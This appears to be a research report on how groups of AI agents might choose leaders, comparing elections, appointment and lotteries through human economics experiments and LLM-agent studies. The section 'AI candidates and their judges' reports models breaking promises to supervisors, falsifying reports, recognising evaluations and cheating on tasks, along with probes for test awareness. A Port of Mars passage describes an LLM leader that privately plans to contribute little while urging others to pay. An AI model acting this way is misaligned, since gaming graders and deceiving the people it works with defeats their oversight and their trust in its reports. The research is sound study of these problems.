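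All three therefore say publicly that people should stay in charge. Amodei opposed letting AI govern, but his view on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or writing software was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*).

The same distinction applies to groups of agents. Letting agents elect a leader does little harm if the leader only completes tasks, such as deciding which agent repairs the database. But if the leader decides whether the firms need backups, it is settling what the firms' interests are, so the firms have a much stronger reason to appoint it themselves or keep that decision.

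### Where appointment can fail

People may choose a bad leader or give a leader poor instructions. In the hardest version of the software queue, four users each wanted a change included in a release, but the testing machine couldn't check all four before the deadline. Paliskara and colleagues tried several ways of organising the agents.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 65% | 55% |
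| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Leader, with a priority order and the last change dropped | 95% | 96% |
| No leader, but all agents know the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| No leader, with the order and an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |

Groups did worse with a leader who had no guidance than with no leader. The priority order, which the agents' instructions attributed to a human release manager, helped most. Agents that had it could do about as well without a leader as with one. These figures are rough because the arrangements with a priority order had only four or five runs each, but they suggest that people can sometimes help a group more by setting its priorities than by choosing its leader.

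A leader also made little difference to the group meals and trips. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 agents, and 46% succeeded with nothing changed. When only a leader could place the final order, 47% succeeded. When the software instead blocked any order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Appointing a leader is a poor remedy when agents fail because they act before reading their messages.

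People may also not know which agent is fit to lead. The agents work together all day and may notice that one of them often breaks its promises, while a manager sees only a summary. Good records would reduce this disadvantage. In the first elections held by Kocher and colleagues, voters saw little more than each member's average past contribution, and 19 of 24 groups elected their highest contributor. A manager with the same figures could have made the same choice.

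The speed at which agents work is a harder problem. The agents that worked on OpenAI's fluid-motion proof sent each other more than eight messages a second. At that rate, a group that waited ten minutes for a person to replace a failed leader would send about 5,000 messages in the meantime. People can prepare by naming a deputy and having the software suspend a leader that breaks a fixed limit. They would then make the important decisions before the work starts, but they would have to foresee what could go wrong.

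Some groups also have nobody with the right to appoint a leader. A company can choose one for its own agents, but when agents from four firms work together, each firm may want a leader that favours it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that designers can't assume a shared workspace will have a leader. If the firms can't agree, an election among their agents may be the only option left, but a firm that brought in more agents than the other three combined could win every vote.

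### Agents nominate, people confirm

A compromise would let the agents propose a leader and require a person to approve the choice. The agents would contribute what they know about each other, and the person would check that the nominee suits the people the group serves. To save time, the nominee could start immediately, with limited powers until approved. For example, it could assign tasks but not delete data.

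Suppose that agents nominate an unfit leader 20% of the time, and that the reviewer rejects three-quarters of unfit nominees and a tenth of fit ones. The reviewer would reject 23% of nominations, and about 6.5% of approved leaders would be unfit, down from 20%. But if the reviewer couldn't tell fit nominees from unfit ones, requiring approval would only add delay.

None of the studies described here tested this arrangement. In *Aligning AI Teams*, people created the role and an agent filled it, but no person confirmed the choice. An older simulation, *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), let agents nominate and elect their own leaders without human approval. The agents nominated others about five times as often as themselves and quickly agreed with each other, but sometimes for false reasons. One agent nominated another for being the first to suggest a search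 strategy, although the nominee had not suggested any. A reviewer would have had to check the conversation, not just the nomination, to find the mistake.

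## Can voters recognise a trustworthy leader?

Voters can choose a bad leader through an honest mistake or because a candidate misled them. The more authority the leader will have, the more a selfish candidate gains by acting generously until the vote is over.

The four views disagree about how well a group can cope with this. Supporters of elections rely heavily on voters picking good leaders, which works only if candidates' past conduct predicts their conduct in office. If it doesn't, elected leaders would be no better than leaders chosen by lottery. Groups would then have more reason to limit what any leader can do, to vote on rules that don't depend on anyone's character, or to let people who know more about the candidates choose the leader.

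### Candidates who pretend

*Choosing a Public-Spirited Leader* (Markussen and Tyran, 2017) tested leader selection with 234 first-year economics students in Copenhagen. The students first played five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three, reshuffled each round. Each student had 20 points a round, and each point contributed gave every member of the group half a point. The students knew that others could not observe their choices, and did not know that an election would follow.

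The researchers then explained the second half of the experiment, in which students would play one more round, take a test of 15 logic puzzles and join a new group of three to choose a leader. Before voting, they might see how much each candidate had contributed in that round and how many puzzles each had solved. They could not vote for themselves, except in some tie-breaks.

The leader controlled all 60 of the group's points. If the leader contributed everything, each of the three members earned 30. If the leader kept everything, the leader earned 60 and the others nothing.

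Every student decided what to do as leader before learning who had won, so Markussen and Tyran could compare the winners with the losers. In 42 groups, voters saw the candidates' records. In the other 36, either voters saw no records or the leader was picked at random.

The most common choice was to keep all 60 points, which 42% of students did. About 18% contributed everything, and the average contribution was 22 points, or 36%. If every group had chosen its most generous member, leaders would have contributed 68% of their points, so choosing well could have helped a great deal.

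Voters who could see the records used them sensibly. In their groups, 74% of the winners had made the highest observed contribution or tied for it, and only three of the 42 had made the lowest. Puzzle scores had no clear effect on who won. But the winners were no more generous than the losers, and they contributed only 4.7 percentage points more than the leaders in the other 36 groups, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

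In the groups with records, the observed contributions only weakly predicted how students would lead, explaining about 5% of the variation. A student who had given all 20 points would typically contribute about 30 of the 60 as leader, compared with 17 for a student who had given nothing.

Markussen and Tyran mainly blame selfish candidates who behaved well before the vote. They counted 26 "pretenders", who gave all 20 points in the observed round and then chose to keep everything as leader. Fifteen of them were in groups where voters saw the records, and nine of those 15 won. Pretenders led about a fifth of these groups.

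Pretenders lost 10 points, since they got back half of the 20 they contributed, and winning could bring them 60. On average, they earned about as much as selfish candidates who contributed nothing in the observed round. Selfish candidates who contributed only part of their points earned less than either group, because a partial contribution didn't win enough votes to make up for the points they lost.

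Some students appear to have pretended to be generous before the election. While 11% of students went from giving everything in the observed round to giving nothing as leader, fewer than 2% made the same switch between the first two rounds of the experiment. Contributions also rose just before the election, but this is weaker evidence because people often contribute more after a break in this kind of game.

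#### When pretending pays

The damage from pretending depends on how many candidates are honest. Markussen and Tyran's model has public-spirited candidates, who always contribute everything, and selfish ones, who contribute only when they benefit from it. If a share *p* of candidates is public-spirited, a lottery picks one with probability *p*. If voters could tell the two types apart, a group of three would get a public-spirited leader whenever it had at least one such member, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

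When selfish candidates can pretend, more of them do so until they no longer gain by it. At that point, a share *t* of all candidates contribute everything before the vote, where *t* = (2*p* − 1 + √(1 − 2*p*))/*p*. Only *p*/*t* of those contributors are public-spirited, so the chance of a public-spirited leader falls to (1 − (1 − *t*)³) × *p*/*t*. These formulas hold only when *p* is below about 45%, because above that level selfish candidates don't gain by pretending.

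| Public-spirited candidates | Chance of a public-spirited leader by lottery | By vote, when selfish candidates can pretend | By vote, when voters can tell the types apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 38% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 88% |

When half of the candidates are public-spirited, a candidate who only pretends to be faces strong competition for votes and would probably earn 30 points even if someone else led. Elections therefore work best in groups that already have many trustworthy members, and add little in groups that badly need help finding one.

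Fewer students pretended to be public-spirited than the model predicts. If 18% of candidates were public-spirited, the model implies that about 86% of the others would pretend to be. In the experiment, only about 27% of the students who would keep everything pretended. The experiment had only 42 elected leaders, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from voting.

### Records from before the campaign

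The elected allocators in the experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon were far more generous than the Copenhagen leaders. Voters saw contributions made before anyone knew about the elections, so candidates had had no reason to pretend. The groups also voted every round and could quickly replace a leader they had misjudged, whereas the Copenhagen groups voted once. The temptation to be selfish was also smaller, because a selfish allocator earned about 63% more than a fair one, while a selfish leader in Copenhagen doubled their earnings.

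Markussen and Tyran's data support the explanation based on voters' information. The data include records of the first five rounds, which voters never saw. If each group's leader had been the member who gave most in those rounds, leaders would have contributed 15 percentage points more than the other members. The explanation assumes that voters would have used these records well. Some students may also have voted against the best candidate to improve their own chances of winning, although Markussen and Tyran estimate that this did less harm than pretending.

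Neither experiment shows that elected leaders outperform randomly chosen ones, so the two conflict less than they appear to. Together they suggest that voters are more likely to choose a good leader if they can see how candidates behaved before campaigning.

### The kindest candidate may not lead best

Recognising the most generous candidate helps only if voters also want to elect it. Agents in AgentElect usually voted for altruistic or prosocial candidates. In a 2015 experiment by Galeotti and Zizzo, which Markussen and Tyran describe, people often chose the most honest candidate even when they could expect another to earn them more money.

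*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) studied leadership in Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers share a base. The base starts with 100 points of health and loses 25 each round. Random events can do further damage, and they become more frequent as health falls. If health reaches zero, everybody loses. Each round, every settler has 10 coins to spend on repairing the base, at one point of health per coin, or on private projects that score points.

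Before any events, the group must spend 25 coins a round to keep the base stable, or five per settler. Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers, with social value orientations ranging from −15 degrees (competitive) to 60 degrees (altruistic). The competitive settler spent about three coins a round on repairs and averaged 10 points a game, while the altruist spent about seven coins and averaged four points.

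The researchers then named one settler as leader. Groups with more altruistic leaders survived less often, and groups led by the settlers at 30 and 60 degrees did worst. Every group had the same five personalities, so differences in membership can't explain this.

Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the altruists were already giving nearly as much as they could, so making one of them leader added little. Selfish leaders pressed the others to pay. One competitive leader told the group that "the Port's health comes first" and then privately planned to contribute a minimal amount. If the others pay enough to keep the base going, such a leader can spend its own coins on winning.

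This is weak evidence for electing selfish agents. The researchers appointed the leaders, who could persuade but not command. A leader who controlled everyone's coins could have taken them. Each group's whole discussion was also generated by a single request to the model that described every settler's personality, so the settlers were not separate agents trying to work out each other's real motives. When everyone knew who the leader was, groups survived in about 83% of games on average, barely more than the 81% for the same mix of settlers with no leader.

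Voters may still need to know more than how generous a candidate is. A good leader also has to get others to contribute, and voters can learn little about that from the candidate's own contributions.

### AI candidates and their judges

Developers face a problem like the Copenhagen voters' when they train a language model. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

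*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. One copy of each version learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse.

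Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. The next table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to score well, and much less honest when it didn't. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. Later versions also sided more often with the grader over users or developers on harmless choices of coding style. All the o3 results come from one training run, and most come from short coding tasks.

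The comparison between voters and graders is an inference that Højmark and colleagues did not test. Both judge an agent's conduct and decide what happens next. But a vote doesn't retrain the model, and a habit learned from automated graders may not carry over to a group of fellow agents. If it does, a candidate's good record may show only that the candidate knew what voters wanted.

#### Do models behave differently in tests?

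Many models can tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest scored highest. However, a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently during one.

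The evidence on whether models act differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention being in a test often behave more safely, but adding or removing such remarks has at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what would happen if they were pretending to be safe during tests.

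Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and a false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one. A candidate might likewise pay little attention to a coming election, but change its conduct once it knows what voters will look at.

One recent model does seem to respond to a plain warning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line about a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on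 an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so good conduct in an obvious test may not extend to everyday work.

### What voters would need

Interviewing the candidates would not reliably show voters which ones are trustworthy. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models can shift towards socially desirable answers when they recognise a personality test. Trial runs are more useful, but only if candidates sometimes fail to recognise them as tests.

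Suppose that half of the candidates are selfish, and that a selfish candidate recognises a trial 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. Of the candidates that pass one trial, 44% would be selfish. After five varied trials, that figure would fall to about 25% if recognising one trial didn't help a candidate recognise the next. If the same clue gave away all five, the figure would stay at 44%.

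Logs of ordinary work are better evidence, particularly if they date from before the agents knew about any election. The four firms could save several weeks of logs from the shared database before announcing a vote. This would fully work only once, because candidates in later elections would know that their everyday conduct counted. Choosing old logs at random would still help, since an agent pretending to be trustworthy would have to do its share of the upkeep all the time instead of just before the vote.

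But logs can't show how an agent would handle power it has never had. In Borah's simulation, GPT-4o-mini agents were moderate as peasants but ruinous as kings. Voters would therefore also want to see each candidate lead something small.

Voters could use evidence from inside a model to judge how far to trust its good record. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six models. In each, the best probe scored a test prompt higher than a real one more than 70% of the time. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar check that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.8 during training. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Such a probe can show that a candidate may have behaved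 well because it thought it was being judged, though not that the candidate is selfish.

It may also be possible to suppress a candidate's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A trial run this way would come close to showing voters how a candidate acts when it doesn't expect to be judged. The four firms might not give each other's agents this access to their models, so they would probably need an outside auditor to run the trial and report the result to the voters.

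## Does being chosen by vote change how leaders and followers behave?

An election could improve how people behave afterwards, even if voters can't tell which candidates are trustworthy. The winner may feel obligated to the voters, and the other members may see the leader as legitimate because of the vote.

Suppose the four firms' agents need a leader to set the rota for database upkeep, and agent B gets the job. Would the other three keep to B's rota more reliably if they had elected B than if B had won a lottery? Would B set a fairer rota? An experiment can answer these questions only if the leader and the leader's powers are the same in both cases. This is hard to arrange because an election usually puts a different leader in charge than a lottery would.

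### Farmers who elected their monitor

Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) tested how a vote affected 1,543 farmers from 50 cooperatives in Uganda. Grossman describes the experiment in detail in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011).

Groups of about ten farmers played a public goods game for six rounds. In each round, every farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and privately decided how many to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally. Some groups played all six rounds this way, while in others one farmer became a monitor after the second round. The monitor still received ten coins a round, but no longer contributed or shared in the pot, and could spend one coin to take three from another farmer. Some of the groups with a monitor elected theirs by secret ballot, and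 the rest drew lots.

Monitors never faced a second vote, so the prospect of re-election could not affect them. Voters also had little information on which to base their choice, because the farmers came from several villages, could not talk during the game, and saw contributions listed without names. Even the monitor did not know who had contributed what, and could only fine everyone who gave a certain amount, such as two coins.

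The next table shows the average share of their coins that farmers contributed.

| | First two rounds | Last four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Monitor chosen by lot | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| Elected monitor | 44.7% | 52.1% |

In the last four rounds, groups with a monitor chosen by lot contributed about 6 percentage points more than groups without one, and groups with an elected monitor contributed another 4 points. Both differences were statistically significant. Having a monitor at all therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the total gain, and electing the monitor accounted for the rest.

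The fines were too small to make full contribution profitable. A farmer gained about eight coins by keeping all ten, and the monitor could fine them only three.

In the first round with a monitor, before any fines had been issued, farmers in groups that had elected their monitor contributed 8.8% more than farmers in groups that had drawn lots. After a fine from an elected monitor, farmers raised their next contribution by almost a full coin, compared with 0.57 coins after a fine from a monitor chosen by lot.

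Voters probably didn't cause the difference by picking better monitors. They tended to choose men and people who were richer, better educated and born locally, but none of these traits predicted contributions in the groups that drew lots. Before taking office, the elected monitors had given about 4.3 coins a round, compared with 5.3 for those chosen by lot.

Fear of fines is harder to rule out. Elected monitors fined about as many people as other monitors did, but they seem to have set a slightly higher standard. In their first round, the smallest contribution that was not fined averaged 4.0 coins, compared with 2.9 under monitors chosen by lot who faced similar contributions. If farmers expected elected monitors to be stricter, they made some of the extra contributions to avoid fines rather than out of respect for the vote.

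The farmers faced a similar dilemma when selling their coffee. A cooperative can negotiate a better price if it has a lot to sell, but members may sell to a middleman instead. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) found that farmers who deferred more to authority in the game also tended to cooperate more outside it. According to Grossman's thesis, farmers who sold through their cooperative contributed more than other farmers in games with an elected monitor, but not significantly more in the other games. Members who knew how their cooperative had elected its manager were about 12 percentage points more likely to sell through it.

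These links suggest that behavior in the game partly reflects how the farmers cooperate in real life. They don't show that elections increased coffee sales, since members who are already active in the cooperative are more likely both to sell through it and to know how it chose its manager.

### Groups that handed over the power to punish

People can also choose a leader gradually, without an election. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) gave 350 students in the Netherlands a way to do this as they played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In the main version, each round from the third onwards went as follows.

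1. **Transfer.** Each member has one unit of punishment power and can give some or all of it to others. Everyone then sees how much power each member holds. Members can change their transfers every round.
2. **Contribution.** Each member receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.3 tokens to its owner.
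3. **Punishment.** Members see who gave what and can pay to punish each other. Each token spent removes as many tokens from the target as the punisher has units of power.

Concentrating power lets a punisher take away more tokens for each token spent. A member who contributes nothing gains 14 tokens by keeping all 20. Someone with one unit of power can take at most 10 tokens from that member, too few to cancel the gain, but someone with three units can take 15 by spending five.

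In 27 groups, members transferred power as they wished. In 16 others, every member kept one unit of power throughout. Another 27 groups each had to copy the transfers of one of the voluntary groups, seat by seat. If the person in the second seat of the original group held 2.4 units in round eight, so did the person in the second seat of the copy, whether or not the other members of the copy wanted that.

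All three kinds of group started by contributing about half of their tokens. Contributions then fell steadily in the groups with fixed power, but rose slightly in those where members could transfer power freely. Contributions also declined in the copied groups, and the trend was not significantly different from that in the fixed-power groups. Concentrated power therefore did little to sustain cooperation when members hadn't chosen it.

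When members could transfer power voluntarily, contributions rose over time in 17 of the 27 groups and fell in the other 10. The two sets of groups started with similar contributions, and for most of the game their members gave away similar amounts of power. But the successful groups increasingly gave it to the person who had most consistently punished free-riders, while the others spread it around or passed it in circles.

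Legitimacy may have contributed to this success, but the experiment can't separate it from selection. In voluntary groups, power usually went to people who contributed and were willing to pay to punish others, while in copied groups it went to whoever sat in the corresponding seat, perhaps a free-rider or someone who disliked punishing. The 10 groups that failed had also chosen freely, which suggests that selection mattered. Also, only the voluntary groups could take power back from someone who misused it.

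The powerful members tended to earn less than the rest of their group, because they paid for much of the punishment themselves. But they had no way to take tokens for their own use, so the experiment provides little evidence about leaders who control a group's money.

### Do elected leaders repay their voters?

In *Does "being chosen to lead" induce non-selfish behavior?*, Drazen and Ozbay (2019) studied leaders who had more opportunity to be selfish. In each of 20 rounds, they divided 120 University of Maryland students into new groups of two candidates and one citizen. Everyone received a random preferred policy, a number from 0 to 100. In half of the sessions the citizen chose which candidate would lead, and in the other half a computer chose at random. The leader then set the policy, and each person earned 100 points minus the distance between the policy and their preferred number.

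For example, suppose the leader prefers 40 and the citizen prefers 60. If the leader sets the policy at 40, the leader earns 100 points and the citizen earns 80. If the leader compromises on 45, the leader earns 95 and the citizen earns 85.

Citizens knew nothing about the candidates except their preferred numbers, so they couldn't select the kinder one. Leaders also had no chance of being re-elected by the same citizen. Even so, elected leaders moved away from their own preferred policy in 39.7% of decisions, compared with 25.3% for appointed leaders. When elected leaders moved, 77% of their policies helped the citizen and 56% helped the losing candidate, with some helping both. Appointed leaders showed no clear preference between the two. Drazen and Ozbay concluded that elected leaders were returning a favor to the citizen who had elected them.

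The journal that published the experiment also had a laboratory in Valencia, Spain, repeat it with another 120 students. Drazen, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2019) report the opposite result in *A Journal-Based Replication of "Being Chosen to Lead"*.

| Share of decisions in which leaders gave up some of their own earnings | Elected | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Valencia | 53% | 69% |

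In the two experiments combined, elected leaders were unselfish in about 46% of decisions and appointed leaders in about 47%. Drazen and colleagues suggest that students in the two countries may have different ideas about what a leader owes to others, or that both results may be due to chance. Chance is more plausible than the original statistics suggest, because the analysis treated nearly 800 decisions as independent when they came from only 80 candidates in eight sessions.

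Being elected may matter more when the winner has made a promise. In an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues (2014), which Drazen and Ozbay describe, five voters chose between two candidates, and the winner decided how much money to share with them. Voters did better with an elected leader than with a randomly chosen one, but only if the candidates had campaigned by saying how much they would share. Nothing forced the winners to keep their word, but they partly did, probably because people dislike lying. The pretenders in Markussen and Tyran's experiment, by contrast, had made no promises.

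That result may not apply to AI agents, because some models, such as Qwen in the game by Seyedin and colleagues, break promises easily.

Elected leaders may also work harder. In an experiment by Brandts and colleagues (2015), again described by Drazen and Ozbay, leaders sent messages to encourage a group of workers. Elected leaders sent more useful messages than randomly chosen ones, and their groups improved more. But workers responded no differently to a message when its sender had been elected. The vote seems to have changed how the leaders behaved here, whereas the effect in Uganda seems to have been on the followers.

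Elected leaders may feel obliged only to the voters. Grossman (2014) compared elected and appointed leaders of Ugandan farmer associations. The elected leaders were more generous to members, but both kinds were equally selfish towards people outside the association. Since these were real leaders, the elections may have selected different kinds of people rather than changed how they behaved. Supporters of having humans appoint the leaders of AI agents could still cite the result, because the people the agents serve would be outsiders in the agents' election.

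### Ignoring the vote at random

When a group votes for a rule and then follows it, the vote may not be the cause. Groups that vote for cooperative rules probably have more cooperative members, who would have behaved well anyway. Members also learn from the result that others want to cooperate.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) separated these effects in an experiment. Participants played a game in which each person gained by not cooperating, then voted on whether to change the payoffs to make cooperation more attractive. The vote decided the payoffs in some groups, and a computer picked them at random in the others. The researchers then compared people who had voted the same way and ended up with the same payoffs. Those whose payoffs had been decided by vote cooperated more.

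*The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation* (Schories, 2022) applied this method to leaders. In Hamburg, 280 participants in groups of four played ten rounds in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, that player earned 30 and the other 60. A player therefore earned 10 more points by not cooperating, whatever the other player did.

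Each participant then privately said whether, as leader, they would change the payoffs by cutting the 60 to 48. After this change, cooperating is the better choice for anyone who is at least five-sixths sure that the other player will cooperate. Half of the participants elected their group's leader, knowing how each member had played but not whether each would change the payoffs. The rest had a leader chosen by lot. In both cases, the computer followed the leader's decision half of the time and otherwise picked the payoffs at random. It told everyone what the leader had decided and whether that decision had set the payoffs.

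The next table shows how many participants cooperated in the first round afterwards.

| Who decided, and what | Groups with an elected leader | Groups with a random leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader changed the payoffs | 85% | 80% |
| The computer changed the payoffs | 69% | 80% |
| The leader kept the old payoffs | 25% | 33% |
| The computer kept the old payoffs | 56% | 68% |

Cooperation was about 17 percentage points higher when an elected leader, rather than the computer, had changed the payoffs. With a randomly chosen leader, it made no difference to cooperation whether the leader or the computer had changed them. Some of the 17-point gap arose because the groups differed in how many members had wanted the change. After accounting for this and for the effect of the new payoffs, Schories attributes 78% of the increase in cooperation to the fact that an elected leader made the choice.

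Whether the elected leader or the computer had made the change affected cooperation most among people who had opposed it. Of these people, 64% cooperated when their elected leader had made it and 40% when the computer had. Among those in favour, the figures were 94% and 82%. This pattern is what one would expect if elections give leaders legitimacy, since the people who disagree with a decision are the ones who need a reason to accept it.

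The result can't be due to elected leaders being more cooperative. Although 43% of voters said they had chosen someone who seemed cooperative, the winners had cooperated in an average of 2.5 of the first ten rounds, compared with 3.5 for the other members. After the vote, elected leaders cooperated in 5.8 of ten rounds and random leaders in 6.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A bad decision may also do more harm when an elected leader makes it. Only a quarter of participants cooperated after their elected leader kept the old payoffs, less than half the share who cooperated when the computer kept them. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because everyone in the first case knew their leader had rejected the more cooperative option, while some in the second case knew theirs had wanted it.

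The main finding also rests on few groups. Elected leaders changed the payoffs in 12 groups and the computer did so in eight, and the difference was only weakly significant. Other experiments have produced mixed evidence of such an effect. Schories notes that Sutter and colleagues (2010) used a similar random override and found that whether the vote counted made no significant difference. Gallier (2020) found an effect only among people who had not wanted the rule, which fits the Hamburg results. In China, unlike in Gatiso and Vollan's Ethiopian experiment, participants complied more with a rule that came from outside. Vollan and colleagues (2017) attribute this to a culture of obedience to authority.

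### When an election replaces a custom

Legitimacy can come from a vote, from tradition (as with a village chief) or from force of personality (as with a popular organiser). The Ugandan farmers were used to electing the managers of their cooperatives, so electing a monitor fitted their idea of how someone should get such a job.

In *Elections and Collective Action* (2015), Kate Baldwin and Eric Mvukiyehe compared Liberian communities that elected their clan chiefs after the country's civil wars, when such elections were new, with communities that kept choosing theirs in the customary way. Elections reduced contributions to public goods and increased confrontational collective action, such as protests. They had little effect on other political participation.

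One possible reason is that the old procedure already gave chiefs a recognised right to lead, while an election left some people on the losing side. Elections may still have improved chiefs' conduct, even if communities became less willing to follow them. Drazen and Ozbay cite a 2011 version of the study as evidence that elected leaders choose policies that serve the community better.

### Would AI agents care about a leader's mandate?

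Language models learn from human writing, in which elected officials often have a stronger claim to obedience than people who took charge without a vote. An agent might therefore follow an elected leader more willingly, or it might ignore how the leader came to power and consider only the payoffs. Borah's test with neutral names suggests that a title alone may not change much, but it didn't vary how the kings gained power.

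Neither AgentElect nor the game by Seyedin and colleagues isolated the effect of the vote itself, so neither settles the question.

A better test could combine the random override with running the same moment twice, which is impossible with people.

1. **Vote.** Five agents play several rounds without a leader and then elect one. The program saves the run at this point.
2. **Copy.** The program continues the run in two copies. In the first, it counts the vote and the winner takes office. In the second, it announces that it will ignore the vote and draws lots. The researchers repeat the draw from the saved point until it picks the same agent.
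3. **Play.** The leader has the same powers in both copies, and the agents know how it got the job.
4. **Compare.** The researchers measure how much the other agents contribute, and how much the leader takes for itself.

Researchers could isolate the followers' response by having the leader follow a script, with the same messages and fines in both copies. They could isolate the leader's response by scripting the other agents instead. Some runs should also give the leader no power to punish. If agents still contributed more under an elected leader in those runs, fear of fines could not be the reason, though it might have been in Uganda.

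Agents could also be reacting to the word "elected" rather than to having taken part in the vote. Researchers could check this with a third copy, removing the vote from the agents' memory and telling them only that their leader had won one. If they behaved as they did in the first copy, the word alone would be enough, and a leader could gain obedience by falsely claiming to have won a vote.

In a fourth copy, researchers could tell the agents that the people they work for had appointed the leader. Developers train models to follow people's instructions, so agents might defer more to an appointed leader than to one they had elected. If so, legitimacy would be an argument for appointing leaders.

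The experiment would need many runs. The vote in Uganda raised contributions by about 4 percentage points. If the effect in AI groups were the same size, and average contributions typically varied by about 15 points from group to group, a comparison of separate groups would need about 190 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, far more than AgentElect's ten. Copies of the same saved run would probably differ less, so fewer might be enough.

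If agents turned out to behave the same in every copy, the four firms would lose nothing by appointing agent B without a vote, provided they already knew B was the right choice and could remove it later.

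## Do re-election and openness restrain a leader?

The power to remove agent B later protects the other three agents only if they can tell how B has behaved. If B sets the upkeep rota and writes the only record of who did the work, it can skip its own shifts and log them as done.

To vote out a leader, the voters also have to agree on a replacement. Suppose five agents, including a leader that has been cheating, vote by plurality. The leader and an ally both vote for the leader. If the other three each vote for themselves, the leader stays in office with two votes out of five. A separate vote on whether to dismiss the leader would avoid this, because the three would only have to agree that it should go.

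Finally, voters must still be able to remove the leader when they want to. A leader that can fine its critics may pressure them into supporting it, and one that controls the server could cancel the election.

Even a reliable vote deters a leader from cheating only if the expected loss from being voted out exceeds the gain. Suppose cheating gains a leader *G* tokens, voters find out with probability *s*, and discovery lowers the leader's chance of re-election by *d*. If another term is worth *V* tokens to the leader, cheating leaves the leader worse off on average when *G* < *s* × *d* × *V*.

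In the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, a selfish allocator gained 85 tokens but was about 63 percentage points less likely than a fair one to win the next vote. Even if voters always noticed, the vote would have deterred a purely selfish allocator only if another term was worth at least about 134 tokens. The unpaid office was probably worth far less. Paying leaders would raise *V*, the value of another term, but it would also give them more reason to hide what they do.

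### Punishers nobody could remove

Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, studied leaders who faced no threat of removal. They had 384 people in Bonn play 30 rounds in 96 groups of four. The payoffs matched those of the four-agent game with a doubled pot. Each member received 20 tokens a round and gained 10 by keeping them all instead of contributing them.

The researchers picked one member of each group at random to be the punisher for all 30 rounds. The punisher also received 20 tokens and a share of the pot, so a selfish punisher could force the others to contribute while keeping its own tokens.

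Punishing cost the punisher nothing. In half the groups, the punisher had 30 punishment tokens a round, each of which took one token from another member. That was just enough to take 10 from each of the other three and cancel their gain from free-riding. In the other half, the punisher had 120, enough to wipe out all three members' earnings in any round.

The groups also differed in what members could see. In some, everyone saw each person's contribution after every round. In the rest, only the punisher saw individual contributions, and the other members saw just the total. Members never learned whom else the punisher had fined, and they could not fine the punisher.

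Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher fined someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. If a punisher contributed 5 tokens and fined a member who contributed 18, the amount of abuse was 13.

| Punisher's power and contributions | Punishers who abused their power at least once | Share of rounds in which those punishers did so | Average abuse (tokens) | Punisher's average contribution | Other members' average contribution |
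|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, hidden | 88% | 61% | 7.2 | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| Low, visible | 83% | 53% | 5.8 | 9.5 | 16.6 |
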